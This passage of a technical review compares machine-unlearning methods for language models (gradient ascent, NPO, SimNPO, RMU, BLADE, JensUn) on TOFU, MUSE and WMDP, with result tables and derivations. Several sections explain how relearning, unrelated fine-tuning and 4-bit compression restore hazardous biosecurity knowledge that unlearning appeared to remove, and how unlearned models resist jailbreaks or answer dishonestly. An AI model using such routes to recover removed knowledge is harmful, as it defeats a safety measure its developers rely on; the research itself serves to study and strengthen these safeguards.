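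With $r = 0$, the method is ordinary gradient ascent. The paper's label vector and its training objective give the normal examples opposite signs, so it is unclear which sign of $r$ means learning from them. On either reading, a negative $r$ makes the ascent term larger. At $r = -4$, its coefficient is at least 3, and the term still has no minimum.

The researchers ran the TOFU comparison themselves, on the 1% task only. With OPT-2.7B, smoothed GA's best forget quality was 0.40, versus 0.10 for GradDiff and 0.03 for NPO with a retain loss. With Phi-1.5, its best was 0.10, versus 0.05 for plain ascent. Because the task has only 40 questions, that difference amounts to one question in the largest gap between the distributions that forget quality compares. With Llama-2-7B, smoothed GA scored 0.0068, the same as plain ascent and GradDiff. Using normal examples written by GPT-4o-mini raised the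 Llama score to 0.27 but lowered the Phi score to 0.0068.

The missing bound became a problem on longer texts. For the Harry Potter task, the researchers copied the baseline scores from an earlier paper and measured perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text. Even at the settings they chose as best, OPT-2.7B ended with a perplexity of at least 670,000, compared with less than 20 under GradDiff and NPO. Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 11 at one setting, compared with 47 under plain ascent and 9 under NPO.

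On MUSE News, smoothed GA scored 1.9 on retain-set KnowMem, compared with 40.5 for NPO with a retain loss and 55.2 for the model before unlearning. The paper marks this as meeting the retention criterion because the score is above zero, but in practice the model had lost the knowledge it was supposed to retain.

### An entropy loss that switches off

A fading weight never quite reaches zero. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, use a loss that does. It raises the entropy of the model's prediction at each position of a forget-set text until the entropy reaches a chosen fraction $\tau$ of its maximum:

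$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the whole predicted distribution at position $t$. Above the threshold, the gradient is exactly zero. If updates elsewhere make the model more certain, the loss applies again.

In the early state of the four-word example, where "historical" has probability 0.90, the entropy is 0.41. One step with $\eta = 1$ changes the logits of the four words by −0.28, +0.14, +0.09 and +0.04, much as ascent does. In the late state the entropy is 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.83 for $\tau = 0.6$, so the logits don't change. Without the clamp, the next step would lower the logit of "literary", now the most likely word, and slightly raise that of "historical", which is the opposite of what ascent would do.

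The loss doesn't use the correct answer. It makes the model uncertain at every position, even where grammar leaves little choice. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $\tau = 0.5$, the threshold equals the entropy of a choice among about 358 equally likely tokens. A retrained model would be far less uncertain about the next word in most sentences. Clamped entropy therefore has an end point, but it differs from the retrained model.

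*BLADE* combines this loss with two safeguards. Before each forgetting step, it takes a few ordinary training steps on the retain set. The forgetting step includes a penalty that grows when the retain loss exceeds a set limit and shrinks slowly afterwards. Training changes only low-rank adapters (LoRA), pairs of small matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared the methods, averaging results over five random seeds. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU's 10% task. The composite score is the harmonic mean of model utility, 1 minus the probability of the forget-set answers, and 1 minus the ROUGE-L score on those answers.

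| Model | Model utility | Probability of forget-set answers | ROUGE-L on forget set | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| GradDiff | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.339 | 0.617 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

BLADE's utility matches the retrained model's, while GradDiff and NPO lose at least a quarter of it. The composite score is less informative because it ranks BLADE far above the retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to imitate. The composite always rises as forget-set scores fall, even when they drop below those of a model that never saw the data. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 check the models' replies, and BLADE again scored well. However, the judge rated reply quality only on retained questions, so incoherent replies to forget-set questions would not have lowered BLADE's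 score.

On MUSE Books, BLADE scored 63.8 on retain-set KnowMem, against 57.4 for NPO and 0.4 for GradDiff. On News, its lead over NPO was smaller (49.0 against 43.5), and it still answered questions about the forget-set articles much better than the retrained model.

In a single-seed ablation on Books, the penalty did far more than the clamp to preserve the model's knowledge. Removing the penalty lowered retain-set KnowMem from 65.8 to 9.2, while removing the clamp by setting $\tau$ to 1 lowered it only to 60.4.

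The same test included other forget losses in the framework. Ascent reduced retain-set KnowMem to 6.0 despite the adapters and the penalty. With the NPO loss, retain-set KnowMem was 66.2, but VerbMem on the forget set was 99.7, so the model had forgotten almost none of the text. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues class both outcomes as catastrophic failures, but the NPO run looks more like a forget loss too weak for the settings. A search over its learning rate or $\beta$ might have changed the result.

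### The Jensen–Shannon loss and its target

Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with the phrase "No idea", repeated until it is as long as the original answer. This is a form of refusal training, in which the true answer loses probability only because the refusal gains it, so JensUn falls outside the divergence-driven family.

The difference from ordinary refusal training lies in the measure of distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

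$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It ranges from zero to $\log 2$, about 0.69. Cross-entropy on a refusal also has a minimum of zero, but no upper limit.

Singh and colleagues argue that the main benefit comes at the start of training, when the refusal is still improbable. Cross-entropy raises the refusal token's logit by $\eta(1-q)$, which is close to $\eta$. The Jensen–Shannon loss raises it by

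$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

For $q = 0.001$, this is about $0.0035\eta$, nearly 300 times smaller. It grows to about $0.15\eta$ around $q = 0.3$ and then shrinks again as the model learns the refusal. The retain loss, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference model on retained text, also has no gradient at the start. The two gradients therefore grow together, and the forget loss doesn't change the model much before the retain loss takes effect. The drawback is that learning starts slowly, especially for a refusal that the original model would almost never give.

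In the paper that introduced it, JensUn reduced forget accuracy on LPF to 0% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 2% for GradDiff and 6% for NPO. Of the methods compared, JensUn also kept the quality of replies to everyday instructions closest to the original model's.

Part of that advantage may come from JensUn's retain loss, which matches the reference model's whole distribution and so doesn't teach the model to give the very short answers in the retain set. Training on those answers likely caused damage in the other LPF runs. The Jensen–Shannon loss itself also appears to help. When Singh and colleagues replaced it with KL divergence, the forget gradient was large from the start, and reply quality dropped early and never recovered.

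### Limiting the parameters

*Stable Forgetting* (2025) leaves the ascent loss in place and limits how far the parameters can move. Its theorem concerns the growth of final-layer weights or gradients under ascent, and the output layer shows how this happens. Let $w_v$ be the weights that turn the context vector $h$ into the logit of token $v$. As in the linear classifier that Zhang and colleagues used to explain the collapse, each step on a forgotten target $y$ moves its weights by about the same amount, so $w_y$ keeps growing in the opposite direction to $h$. The gradient that passes down to the earlier layers is

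$$\nabla_h \log p_y = w_y - \sum_v p_v\, w_v$$

and it grows with the distance between $w_y$ and the weights of the likely tokens. Forgotten examples can therefore disturb the rest of the network more and more, even though the gradient on the target's logit never exceeds 1.

The remedy is a bounded adapter. An ordinary low-rank adapter restricts the directions in which a weight matrix can change, but $BA$ can still become as large as training makes it. The collapse of ascent inside BLADE's adapters shows that low rank alone is not enough. A bounded adapter passes the product through a function $\phi$ whose values stay between $-b$ and $b$:

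$$W = W_0 + \phi(BA)$$

Each output of that layer can then change by at most $b$ times the sum of the absolute values in the layer's input. Training may continue to lower the loss, but not by making the weights ever larger. The bound limits the worst damage but doesn't control the update's direction, so the model can still move away from the retrained one within the permitted range.

### Memorising first, then reversing the change

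*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) avoids ascent altogether. It first trains the model to memorise the forget set even better, using ordinary gradient descent. Extrapolation then moves the parameters the other way. With $\theta_{\mathrm{mem}}$ for the parameters after memorisation and $\kappa$ for the size of the reversal, the basic form is

$$\theta_u = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \kappa\,(\theta_{\mathrm{mem}} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

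Because memorisation is ordinary training, this stage is stable. A developer can also try several values of $\kappa$ afterwards without training again.

Reversing one small memorisation step is the same as taking an ascent step of size $\kappa\eta$, because $\theta_{\mathrm{mem}} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $-\eta\nabla_\theta L$. The methods start to differ only as memorisation continues, because the memorisation gradient shrinks while the ascent gradient grows. The formula doesn't limit $\kappa$, so too large a reversal can still ruin the model.

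Text that the model already knows by heart poses another difficulty. A token with a probability of 0.99 produces a logit gradient of only 0.01 during memorisation, so it contributes little to the parameter change, which mostly reflects tokens the model knows less well. A larger $\kappa$ amplifies the whole change, including features that the forget set shares with other data.

An older method, task vectors, also fine-tunes on the forget set until the model overfits, then subtracts the resulting parameter change. In the MUSE tests for *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, it removed almost nothing. On News, forget-set KnowMem went from 63.7 to 62.5, and VerbMem rose from 56.3 to 66.7. On Books, VerbMem fell only from 99.7 to 98.9. So reversing memorisation is not enough by itself, because the result depends on what the model learns in the first stage and how far the second stage extrapolates.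 A retain loss during memorisation could help with both by keeping shared features out of the parameter change, which would allow a larger reversal.

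## What unlearned models still do, and whether forgetting lasts

Fan and colleagues evaluated twelve unlearning methods on WMDP, using both multiple-choice and written tests to distinguish lost knowledge from a lost ability to answer. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biosecurity text as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. They ran every method for 125 steps of four examples each and tuned the learning rate and retain weight.

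The written test first gave the model two sample questions with short answers, so that a badly formatted reply would not be mistaken for forgetting. The table shows each method's entailment score on the forget-set questions (lower is better).

| Family | Method | Entailment score | Score with GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Before unlearning | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Divergence-driven | GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.01 |
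| | NPO | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | NPO+SAM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | NPO+IRM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Representation misalignment | RMU | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| | RR | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | RMU+LAT | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| | TAR | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal training | ELM | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| | DPO | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| | IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.08 |

NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM are versions of NPO designed to make forgetting last. RR, RMU+LAT and TAR are related to RMU, and RMU+LAT and TAR add training against attempts to undo the unlearning. ELM steers the model towards the answers it would give when prompted to act as a novice. IDK+AP trains the model to answer "I don't know" on the forget set and to keep its normal answers elsewhere.

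The 95% confidence intervals are at most 0.05 wide, and a larger entailment model gave almost the same scores. The gap between RMU and the divergence-driven methods is therefore real, but it doesn't show that those methods forget more selectively.

### What the models write instead

Multiple-choice tests can miss differences between unlearned models. On one question about the risks of synthesising viruses, the original model chose the correct option, B, and wrote out the right answer. After unlearning, the NPO and RMU models both chose D, so they would score the same on it. When answering in writing, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate", while the RMU model produced "it is not the way it is added by someone".

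To see whether such cases had a common cause, Fan and colleagues compared the logits of the letters A to D with those of each model's four top-ranked tokens. NPO had lowered the logits of all four letters to similarly low values. The top-ranked tokens had much higher logits and came from malformed text like the example. RMU changed the letters' ranking but otherwise stayed closer to the original model.

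A multiple-choice test can't detect that a model would almost never write any of the four answer letters, because it compares only the probabilities of those letters. If A, B and C each have a probability of 0.00001 and D has 0.00002, the test records D as the model's answer.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in the first token of the answer. In models unlearned with ascent-based methods, including NPO, that token's distribution had extremely low entropy and was concentrated on a few rare or irrelevant tokens. The squeezing effect would produce this after many steps. The forget set is running text and doesn't single out the letters as targets, so they probably lost probability along with almost every other token.

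### The cost in other written answers

Fan and colleagues also measured general ability in both formats. MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA were multiple-choice. The tests that required written answers were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which gives instructions a program can check, such as a required length.

NPO did much worse than RMU on the written tests. The study describes the two as comparable on multiple choice, but its compression experiment lists MMLU scores of 0.46 for NPO and 0.60 for RMU, so some of the damage also showed up in multiple-choice scores.

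The overall ranking averages four ranks for each method, covering forgetting and utility in both formats. RMU came first. SimNPO was the best of the divergence-driven methods, and DPO, which kept its GSM8K and IFEval scores close to the original model's, was the best of the refusal methods. Across different settings of these three methods, SimNPO could forget more than RMU, but only by losing more utility. RMU forgot more when utility stayed reasonably high.

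Half of this ranking rewards low scores on forget-set questions, and a model that writes gibberish also scores low on those. RMU still came first, which strengthens the case for it. SimNPO's place is less secure because Fan and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, whereas the earlier TOFU examples used 2.5. At $\beta = 2.5$, the fading part of SimNPO's weight falls to one half when the typical token probability is 0.64, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the probability has to drop to about 0.00002. The SimNPO in this benchmark was therefore close to GradDiff with each answer's loss divided by its length, and its results may not carry over to other settings.

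Gu and colleagues' utility tests also show that the ranking of methods within the family is unstable. They tested Zephyr-7B and a second model, which they call Llama-3-8B in their table but Qwen3-8B in their text. One test counts correct answers to general-knowledge questions, and the other measures how often the model follows instructions.

| Method | Zephyr: correct answers | Zephyr: instructions followed | Second model: correct answers | Second model: instructions followed |
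|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1,591 | 99.0% | 1,720 | 100% |
| GradDiff | 53 | 0% | 505 | 89.8% |
| NPO | 53 | 0% | 519 | 76.4% |
| NPO+SAM | 53 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| SimNPO | 1,332 | 95.4% | 39 | 0.8% |
| RMU | 1,597 | 98.4% | – | – |

Zephyr kept most of its abilities after unlearning with SimNPO but lost nearly all of them with NPO. On the second model, SimNPO did far worse than NPO. This was hard to predict from MMLU scores, which were still 55.8% for SimNPO and 50.6% for NPO.

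The main benchmark also covers only one kind of hazardous knowledge and relies on automatic scores, not human readers. Chongyu Fan and Sijia Liu, who worked on the benchmark, also helped create SimNPO and NPO+SAM. Liu was also on the team behind NPO+IRM and is one of Gu's co-authors. The ranking of the divergence-driven methods would therefore benefit from an independent check. The conflict of interest matters less for the overall winner, which came from another group.

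### A check on a larger model

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another developer.

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set: multiple-choice accuracy | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Forget set: entailment score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The two models have similar results in the first four rows, but in the last two, only the RMU model could still solve mathematics problems in writing. NPO almost matched RMU on MathQA, which also tests mathematics, so the difference seems to lie in writing out a solution.

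NPO achieved near-perfect forgetting on Llama but not on Qwen. Qwen still answered 28% of the forget-set questions correctly in writing, although it solved almost none of the GSM8K problems. The study doesn't list Qwen's scores before unlearning, so it is unclear how much RMU itself lowered Qwen's IFEval score.

### Saying "I don't know"

When someone asks an unlearned model about a forgotten subject, the most useful reply would be that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues tested whether unlearned models reply this way. They count a reply about the forget set as dishonest if the model confidently gives the forgotten answer, invents a substitute, or says it doesn't know but stops saying so when asked again.

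One study measured how often each model declined to answer, and whether it still declined after a follow-up question. The second model declined 5.9% of the forget-set questions before unlearning, 0.21% after NPO or GradDiff, and none after SimNPO. On Zephyr, RMU also lowered the rate, from 1.9% to 1.4%.

NPO and SimNPO seemed to do much better when Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" to the multiple-choice questions as option E. The NPO model chose it 71% of the time and the SimNPO model 57%. But when the researchers replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, both models chose it just as often. The original model had picked "I don't know" 12% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 2%, so its choice did depend on what the option said.

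When a further test placed the "I don't know" option at random among the five positions, NPO chose it 19% of the time and SimNPO 21%. A model that always picked E would choose it 20% of the time. The high rates with a fixed position therefore reflected a preference for the letter E. They would also fit the logit evidence if NPO lowers the logits for A to D more than the logit for E, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

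Refusal training has a different weakness, which is that the second model learned to decline some questions that it could still answer. After IDK+AP training, it declined 15% of the forget-set questions, but its multiple-choice accuracy was 70.7%, almost the same as the original model's 71.1%.

Gu and colleagues had more success with their method, ReVa. It starts from an RMU model and shifts its activations on forget-set text towards those it has when it declines an unanswerable question. The resulting Zephyr model declined 61% of the questions at first and 45% after one follow-up. In a longer test, the rate fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds.

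These tests set a standard that unlearning doesn't imply. The original models rarely declined to answer either, and a retrained model would often guess. Gibberish contains no claim that could be dishonest, so the results for NPO and GradDiff are more informative about lost abilities than about honesty. The weather control is still valuable because it shows that a score can look like an admission of ignorance when the model is ignoring the option's text.

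### Further training

Developers and users often fine-tune a model after its release, which can restore what unlearning removed. Relearning means further training on material from the forget set. Fan and colleagues compared relearning with fine-tuning on three unrelated datasets: GSM8K, SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another).

Relearning undid more of the forgetting overall. Among the methods without special protection, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted relearning better than RMU, RR and the refusal methods. Unrelated fine-tuning could reverse this order, with NPO holding up less well than RMU on multiple-choice questions.

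| Forget-set score on Qwen2.5-14B (lower is better) | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After relearning | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After fine-tuning on MNLI | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After fine-tuning on SST-2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Training on MNLI restored the NPO model's score as much as training on the forget set did. The MNLI training ran longer and used more examples, so the two rows don't give a fair comparison of the datasets. But MNLI hardly teaches biosecurity, so most of the knowledge behind those answers must still have been in the NPO model. Any training that makes the model give ordinary short answers again may be enough to recover it.

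RMU's score barely changed under unrelated fine-tuning, but it rose even more than NPO's under relearning. As with NPO, the knowledge was probably still in the model, but less affected by changes to other parts of it.

### Compression

Developers also compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.75 and 0.75. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, 0.1 apart. If unlearning moved every weight by 0.01, only about one in ten would round to a different value, and the rest would round to the same values as the original weights. With 8 bits the values are 0.006 apart, so the change would survive.

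Fan and colleagues found a result of this kind on MUSE Books. The table gives KnowMem scores, which should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

| Method | Data | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Forget set | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| NPO | Retain set | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| RMU | Forget set | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
| RMU | Retain set | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |

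Compression to 4 bits restored much of what NPO had seemed to remove, without any new training. The score after compression is close to the 28.9 that a retrained model reached in the SimNPO experiments, so the compressed model may not retain more knowledge of Harry Potter than a model trained without the books. But that knowledge can't have been gone when the model scored 2.10 before compression. RMU's lower forget-set score after compression doesn't reflect better forgetting, since its retain-set score fell by more than half.

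Compression had little effect on the WMDP results. NPO's accuracy stayed at 0.28 and its MMLU score at 0.46, while RMU's accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.26 and its MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.56.

### Removal or a damaged ability to answer

Divergence-driven methods may resist relearning because they remove knowledge more thoroughly, or because a badly damaged model needs more training before it can output the knowledge it retains. Fan and colleagues suggest the second explanation for a related result. They found that NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff generally resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a restriction) better than RMU and its relatives, and they think this may be because the first three leave models less able to generate text. Across the twelve methods, those more resistant to jailbreaks also tended to be more resistant to relearning.

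The other results support the same conclusion. NPO's advantage disappeared when the further training was unrelated to the forget set. Such training doesn't supply the missing facts, but it can repair a model's ability to answer. Compression also undid NPO's forgetting on Books, where the model still worked well, but not on WMDP, where its MMLU score was already low. This second contrast is weaker evidence because the two experiments used different data and base models.

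A cleaner test is to retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and check whether the others return. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the remaining 20%, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. On cybersecurity questions from WMDP, RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the held-out facts from 57.6% to 28.7%. Retraining raised it to 54.6%, which recovered about 90% of the lost accuracy, even though the retraining data should have revealed very little about those facts.

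They trace this fragility to the directions in which unlearning changes a model's activations. Principal component analysis sorts these directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a few account for most of the variation. Gradient ascent mainly changed these dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. In a simplified linear model of training, the share recovered along a direction with variance $\sigma_k^2$ after $T$ steps is

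$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. By the time a direction has recovered 90%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only 2.3%.

If this were the main cause, moving the forgetting into the minor directions should make it last. When Xiao and colleagues did so with RMU, accuracy after relearning fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%. When they added another technique, which also removes the dominant directions from each gradient, accuracy fell to 43.3%, compared with 50.5% for RMU with that technique alone. The geometry is therefore probably one part of the explanation.

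### Training for lasting forgetting

NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM try to make forgetting last by changing the training itself. The first, which Fan, Jia and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Instead of lowering the forget loss only at the current parameters, it lowers the worst value within a small radius $\rho$ around them:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \leq \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \epsilon) \;\approx\; \min_\theta \big[\,\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta)\rVert\,\big]$$

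The second term favours a flat region, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Relearning the forgotten answers should then require larger changes.

Combining SAM with NPO poses a problem because a small NPO gradient weight $w$ is enough to make the loss look flat. Relearning uses ordinary cross-entropy, whose gradient has no such factor. At $w = 0.01$, the relearning gradient is a hundred times larger than the NPO gradient that SAM has made small.

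NPO+IRM, which Changsheng Wang and colleagues published in the same year, is meant to make forgetting last through fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. It draws on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a way of training models to behave consistently across different datasets. During unlearning, it penalises parameter values at which the loss on another task has a large gradient, so later training on such a task should change the model less. Fan and colleagues used GSM8K as the other task.

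In the paper's benchmark, both versions resisted relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and jailbreaks better than plain NPO. NPO+IRM had an advantage on one of the three fine-tuning tests, GSM8K, because it had trained on that dataset, but it had not trained on the other two, SST-2 and MNLI.

It is doubtful how much of the improvement comes from better removal. Both methods had an entailment score of zero on Llama. The NPO+SAM models that Gu and colleagues tested followed none of the instructions. On the second model, NPO+SAM answered only 2 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 519 for NPO. A model in that state can score well for lasting forgetting because it has so much to relearn.

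### Where each loss stops pushing

Yin and colleagues looked for the weakness in the forget losses themselves. For each answer they measured a margin, the difference in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor:

$$m(t) = \log p(y_t) - \log \max_{v \neq y_t} p(v)$$

In the four-word example, the margin of "historical" is 2.7 in the early state and −4.1 in the late state. Yin and colleagues measured the margin at the position where the model was least certain, because even the retrained model is confident about most of the ordinary words in an answer.

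The comparison covered fourteen methods on TOFU's 10% task, using Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows six of the methods. The last column gives the word overlap (ROUGE-L) between the smallest model's answers and the correct ones after relearning on 20 of the 400 forget-set questions. It covers only questions left out of the relearning.

| Model | Margin, 1B | Margin, 3B | Margin, 8B | ROUGE-L after relearning, 1B |
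|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 | – |
| GradDiff | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 | 0.43 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RMU | −1.22 | −1.66 | −3.62 | 0.47 |
| NPO+SAM | −0.65 | −0.12 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| NPO+IRM | −2.06 | −1.58 | −2.29 | 0.34 |

In the retrained 1B model, the strongest competitor is typically about 55 times as likely as the correct token. After NPO it is about 8 times as likely, and in the 8B model unlearned with SimNPO the correct token is still more likely than its strongest competitor. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the correct token's margin over its strongest competitor stayed above the retrained model's. Yin and colleagues call this the margin cliff.

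Training settles for different reasons under different losses. GradDiff's push on a forgotten token never weakens, so only the retain loss can stop it. The retain loss failed to do this on the 8B model, where GradDiff went past the retrained margin, the one exception among the 42, and the model lost most of its general knowledge. Yin and colleagues left plain gradient ascent out of the comparison because nothing stops its margins from falling.

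Yin and colleagues prove that NPO's push on a token is at most $2(p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this limit drops to 0.1 only when the token's probability has fallen to a ten-trillionth of its former value, so it can't explain why NPO stopped while correct tokens still had probabilities of around one to fifteen per cent. A better explanation is the weight shared by all tokens of an answer, which can shrink while the token that carries the fact is still fairly likely.

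The theorem about the cliff makes the strong assumption that the retain loss keeps the log-odds of the correct tokens, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, above a certain floor. The strongest competitor can't have more than the remaining probability, $1-p$, so the margin is never below the log-odds. If the floor is higher than the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin must be higher too. The measured log-odds were high enough in 34 of the 42 cases, but the theorem doesn't derive the floor from the losses. Each margin also comes from that model's own least certain position, so the comparison may be between different words.

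Yin and colleagues report that models with higher margins regained more after relearning, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.91 depending on model size. The values in their tables give a correlation of only about 0.6 for the fourteen original methods on the 1B model. GradDiff had the lowest margin but regained more than NPO.

Of the protected versions of NPO, NPO+IRM did as well as plain NPO in this test and NPO+SAM did worse. But NPO+SAM had forgotten very little before relearning, averaging 0.76 on four measures of remembered answers, compared with 0.30 for NPO. Its result is therefore weak evidence about whether a flat loss helps once a model has forgotten.

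Word overlap is also a weak sign that facts have returned. TOFU answers repeat the wording of the questions, so the retrained 1B model in the *BLADE* experiments scored 0.38, higher than NPO's 0.35 after relearning. Relearning on 20 answers may have taught the model the style of TOFU answers, and the test can't distinguish this from the return of the facts. The right comparison would have been a retrained model put through the same relearning.

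Yin and colleagues propose margin calibration, a short extra round of training that lowers the margin towards the retrained model's. Its strength depends on how far the margin is above that target, so it doesn't fade just because the token has become unlikely. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions limits the damage. ROUGE-L after relearning fell from 0.41 to 0.18, averaged over the fourteen methods on the 1B model.

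Margin calibration usually overshot by a lot. The average margin on the 1B model ended 30.8 below the retrained model's, and model utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. Only two of the fourteen calibrated models passed TOFU's forget-quality test, which none had passed before calibration. A score of 0.18 is less than half of what the retrained model in *BLADE* reached, so the lasting effect again comes at least partly from answers that became worse than a guess. The damage was smaller on material further from the forget set. On the 3B and 8B models, MMLU scores stayed within three percentage points of their earlier values for eleven of the fourteen methods.

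## What stability costs in models, data and tuning

Gradient ascent needs only a model and a forget set. The methods that restrain it also need retained examples, probabilities from the reference model or extra settings. The table compares five methods. It lists NPO, SimNPO and weighted GA with a cross-entropy retain loss because most of their good results depended on some kind of retain loss. The computation column counts a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two, a common rule of thumb. The column assumes one retain example of equal length for every forget example.

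| Method | Retain data | Reference-model probabilities | Computation per forget example | Settings besides learning rate and number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | no | none | 3 | none |
| GradDiff | yes | none | 6 | $\lambda$ |
| NPO | yes | one per forget-set answer | 7, or 6 if stored beforehand | $\lambda$, $\beta$ |
| SimNPO | yes | none | 6 | $\lambda$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ |
| Weighted GA | yes | none | 6 | $\lambda$, $\alpha$ |

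Dropping the reference model, as SimNPO does, saves very little for a developer who stores that model's log-probabilities before training. This takes one run of the frozen reference model over the forget set and produces one number per answer, or 400 numbers for TOFU's 10% task. Over ten epochs, NPO then takes 61 units of compute per forget example and SimNPO takes 60. Without stored values, NPO takes 70 units and must also keep the reference model in memory, which adds about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

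A KL retain loss requires more resources, because it uses the reference model's whole distribution at every position. For 3,600 retained answers of 40 tokens each and Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, storing these distributions means storing 4.6 billion numbers, or about 9 GB. Otherwise, the reference model must stay in memory and run on every retain example. The TOFU comparison that favoured weighted GA used a KL retain loss throughout, so weighted GA needed the reference model there even though its formula doesn't contain it.

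### Three meanings of "simple"

Papers call an unlearning method simple when it has a short formula, needs few inputs or needs little tuning, but these properties often don't go together. Gradient ascent has the shortest formula and the fewest inputs, but its best stopping time varies so much between tasks that it may need the most tuning.

Fan and colleagues titled their paper *Simplicity Prevails* because SimNPO, unlike NPO, needs no reference model. SimNPO does add one setting, the margin $\gamma$, but this can usually stay at zero. Its $\beta$ and weighted GA's $\alpha$ must both be tuned to how strongly the model has memorised the forget set.

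### The number of steps and the choice of facts

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Confess What You Know* how much the results depend on the number of ascent steps. They took a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 invented TOFU authors and trained it to forget five of the ten. In a second run, they added to the forget set five facts per author that the model had never seen, as might happen when someone requests deletion without knowing what the model has memorised. The table gives the average token probability of the correct answers.

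| Steps | Requested facts | Other facts, same authors | Other authors | Requested facts, with unknown facts added | Other authors, with unknown facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 | – | – |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 | 0.623 | 0.744 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 | 0.410 | 0.485 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 | 0.292 | 0.412 |

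After 12 steps, the model had unlearned little of the target material and lost almost nothing else. By step 36, its probability on facts about untargeted authors had fallen by a quarter. Facts about the 20 targeted authors that weren't listed for removal lost probability no faster than facts about other authors, so gradient ascent removed the listed answers without selectively removing other facts about the same people.

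Adding the unknown facts roughly doubled the damage. At step 36, the requested facts had similar probabilities in both runs, but the probability of answers about other authors had dropped by 0.51 with the unknown facts and by 0.25 without them. Under ascent, unknown facts start with far larger gradients than memorised ones, so they dominate the early updates. NPO would have the same problem at first because it gives every answer a starting weight of 1. SimNPO and weighted GA give improbable answers very small weights, so the unknown facts should have little effect on their updates, but Kim and colleagues tested neither method.

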